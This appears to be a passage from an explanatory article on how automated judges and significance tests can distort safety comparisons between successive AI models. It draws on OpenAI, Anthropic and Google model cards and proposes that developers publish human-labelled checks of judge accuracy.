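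Some invented error rates show how much a difference in the judge's accuracy between versions could matter. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the August version's unsafe answers about self-harm but only 60% of the October version's, and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers from both. The true reduction in unsafe answers would then be 49%, compared with the 61% implied by the reported rates. There would be no real improvement if the judge caught only about 31% of the October version's unsafe answers about self-harm, or about 9% of those about psychosis, mania and delusions.

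A judge error that large is possible but unlikely, and the clinicians' reviews make it even less likely that the whole improvement is false. The size of the improvement is much less certain, especially because the new tests focused on cases that existing models handled badly.

### What the McNemar test can show

OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test in the GPT-5.5 Instant card to check whether scores had changed by more than chance. Both models answer the same prompts, and the test uses only the prompts on which the judge's verdicts differ. If neither model is more likely to fail, each of these prompts is like a coin toss, equally likely to count against the old model or the new one. With b prompts that only the old model fails and c that only the new model fails,

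p = 2 × P(X ≥ the larger of b and c), where X is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses

When both models answer the same prompts, developers can compare them using only the prompts on which their verdicts differ. If the models were equally safe, each of these verdicts would be equally likely to count against either one. The p-value is twice the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in the same direction, capped at 1. For example, if 30 verdicts differ and 22 count against the new model, p is 0.016. Using the same prompts removes much of the random variation that would come from giving one model harder prompts.

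A significance test on the judge's labels can't detect whether the judge's error rate differs between the models. Suppose people label both models' answers unsafe on the same 50 of 500 prompts. The judge raises no false alarms, but it catches 40 of the old model's unsafe answers and only 25 of the new model's. On 20 prompts, it catches both. It therefore flags only the old model on 20 prompts and only the new model on five, and a paired test gives a p-value of 0.004. The reported rate of unsafe answers falls from 8% to 5%, although the rate based on human labels is 10% for both models.

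A result that isn't statistically significant needs care too. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in every category except gore and sexual content, and defines comparable as "not statistically significantly different". The table gives the reported harm rates for four successive Instant models, with an asterisk for a significant change from GPT-5.3:

| Type of harm | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
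|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 7.9% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 9.3% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Extremism | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Hate | 7.7% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Self-harm | 16.4% | 6.4% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Gore | 15.6% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 29.7%* |
| Sexual content | 6.8% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 19.4%* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.6% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% |

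The rate of unsafe answers about hate nearly doubled from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5, but the increase was not statistically significant. For extremism, the published scores and the lack of an asterisk marking significance are consistent with a set of 53 prompts on which GPT-5.5 gave three unsafe answers and GPT-5.3 gave none. Three differences in the same direction give a p-value of 0.25. With no unsafe answers from GPT-5.3, the difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level only if GPT-5.5 had given at least six.

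Testing only against the previous model can also miss a gradual decline. The rate for sexual content involving minors rose with every release, from 7.6% to 19.0%, but the last increase wasn't statistically significant on its own. Testing GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.1 would have been more informative.

Outside reviewers have criticised how developers present declines like these. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre for AI security and safety, found that Anthropic had reported worse results on self-harm and other risks under a reassuring headline. The reviewers found similar declines in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation and consider the problem common across the industry.

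OpenAI corrects scores for answer length on one test, HealthBench, which covers health advice. Judges give longer answers higher scores on this test, partly because longer answers have more chances to meet the scoring criteria. OpenAI measured this effect by running several models at different verbosity settings, then adjusted scores by 2.99 points for every 500 characters above or below 2,000. It also rescored earlier models after updating the test.

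Adjusting for answer length shrinks GPT-5.5 Instant's gain over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.0 points to 1.8, because the newer model's answers were longer. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the August models, wrote shorter answers than GPT-5.5 Instant, so its gain over that model grows from 1.2 points to 3.6. Some longer answers may be better, so the adjustment could remove real differences in quality along with the judge's bias. Still, developers could make similar adjustments for the effects of apologies and fictional framing on safety judges.

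### A self-harm decline that didn't appear online

OpenAI also tests models in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user is adversarial and reacts to what the model writes, and the judge checks every reply instead of only the last. In the August card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. In online experiments, however, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate the discrepancy.

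Both results could be correct. The offline test uses unusually difficult conversations, and a model might get worse at those without getting worse at typical ones. OpenAI also runs its offline tests of disallowed content without the extra safeguards that protect users in the product.

The online experiment could also have missed a real decline. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It explained that when cases are this rare, even an accurate detection system can flag more irrelevant conversations than relevant ones.

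Suppose a detector flags 99% of relevant messages and 1% of the rest. Only about 5% of the messages it flags will be relevant. If the rate of undesirable responses to relevant messages rose from 2% to 3%, the rate across all flagged messages would rise only from 0.09% to 0.14%. Even with a perfect judge, an experiment would need about 80,000 flagged messages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, the experiment would need about 800,000 per model. ChatGPT has enough traffic for either, but OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiment.

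### Anthropic's rescored baselines

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also compares new models with rescored older ones. Notes under many of the tables say that older models' results differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates", but don't specify whether the judge, the prompts or something else changed.

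For one test of resistance to cyberattack requests, Anthropic switched to a newer model as the judge that looks for cheating, removed two tasks, added seven and ran each model eight times. It then reran the test on three earlier models, so all four models' scores come from the same judge.

Anthropic also replaced its test of influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts, with a broader one. The new criteria count partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful, even if the model doesn't finish the task. Scores from the old test would therefore be a poor baseline for scores from the new one. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had also updated its test of tracking and surveillance.

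The September card includes an example of how a judge's standard can affect a comparison. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but give related practical details, for instance declining to name an injection dose while explaining how to inject more safely.

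Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use, so a more lenient policy might shrink the gap. Its policy experts read transcripts and describe the pattern, which helps readers interpret the score, but the card doesn't give the share of flagged responses that the experts considered harmful.

The order of the two models also depends on the setting. With the system prompt used on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%. Anthropic's margins of error are only 0.08 and 0.14 points, but they reflect variation in the test results, not systematic errors by the judge. The gap is 0.99 points, so a difference of one percentage point in the judge's false positive rate between the two models could account for all of it.

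### Google's score changes without levels

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives automated safety results only as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. All five changes are 0.33 percentage points or less. Without the original scores, a reader can't tell whether a change of 0.33 points is a large or a small share of the failures. The later *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card reports its results the same way.

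Google says it refined its automated tests to reduce false positives and false negatives, and warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. It doesn't report how much either error rate fell.

People at Google also reviewed content that the automated tests had flagged, and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This is useful evidence that the new model hadn't become much more dangerous, but it doesn't cover harm that the judge missed. Discounting only the losses also favours the new model, because some of its apparent gains may be mistakes too.

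### Human checks that developers could publish

None of these comparisons of harmful answers reports, for each model, the judge's error rates or how well it agreed with people. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI says that GPT-4o's ratings in a different test, which looks for gender stereotypes, were consistent with human ratings, but it gives no figure.

All three companies already have people read some of the answers. These readers could label a random sample from each model without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the companies could publish a two-by-two table for each model comparing the labels with the verdicts. Deliberately difficult prompts would reduce the number of labels needed, because they produce more harmful answers. If 30% of answers are harmful, about 210 labels per model would be enough to detect a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.7, compared with 3,100 if 2%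 are harmful.
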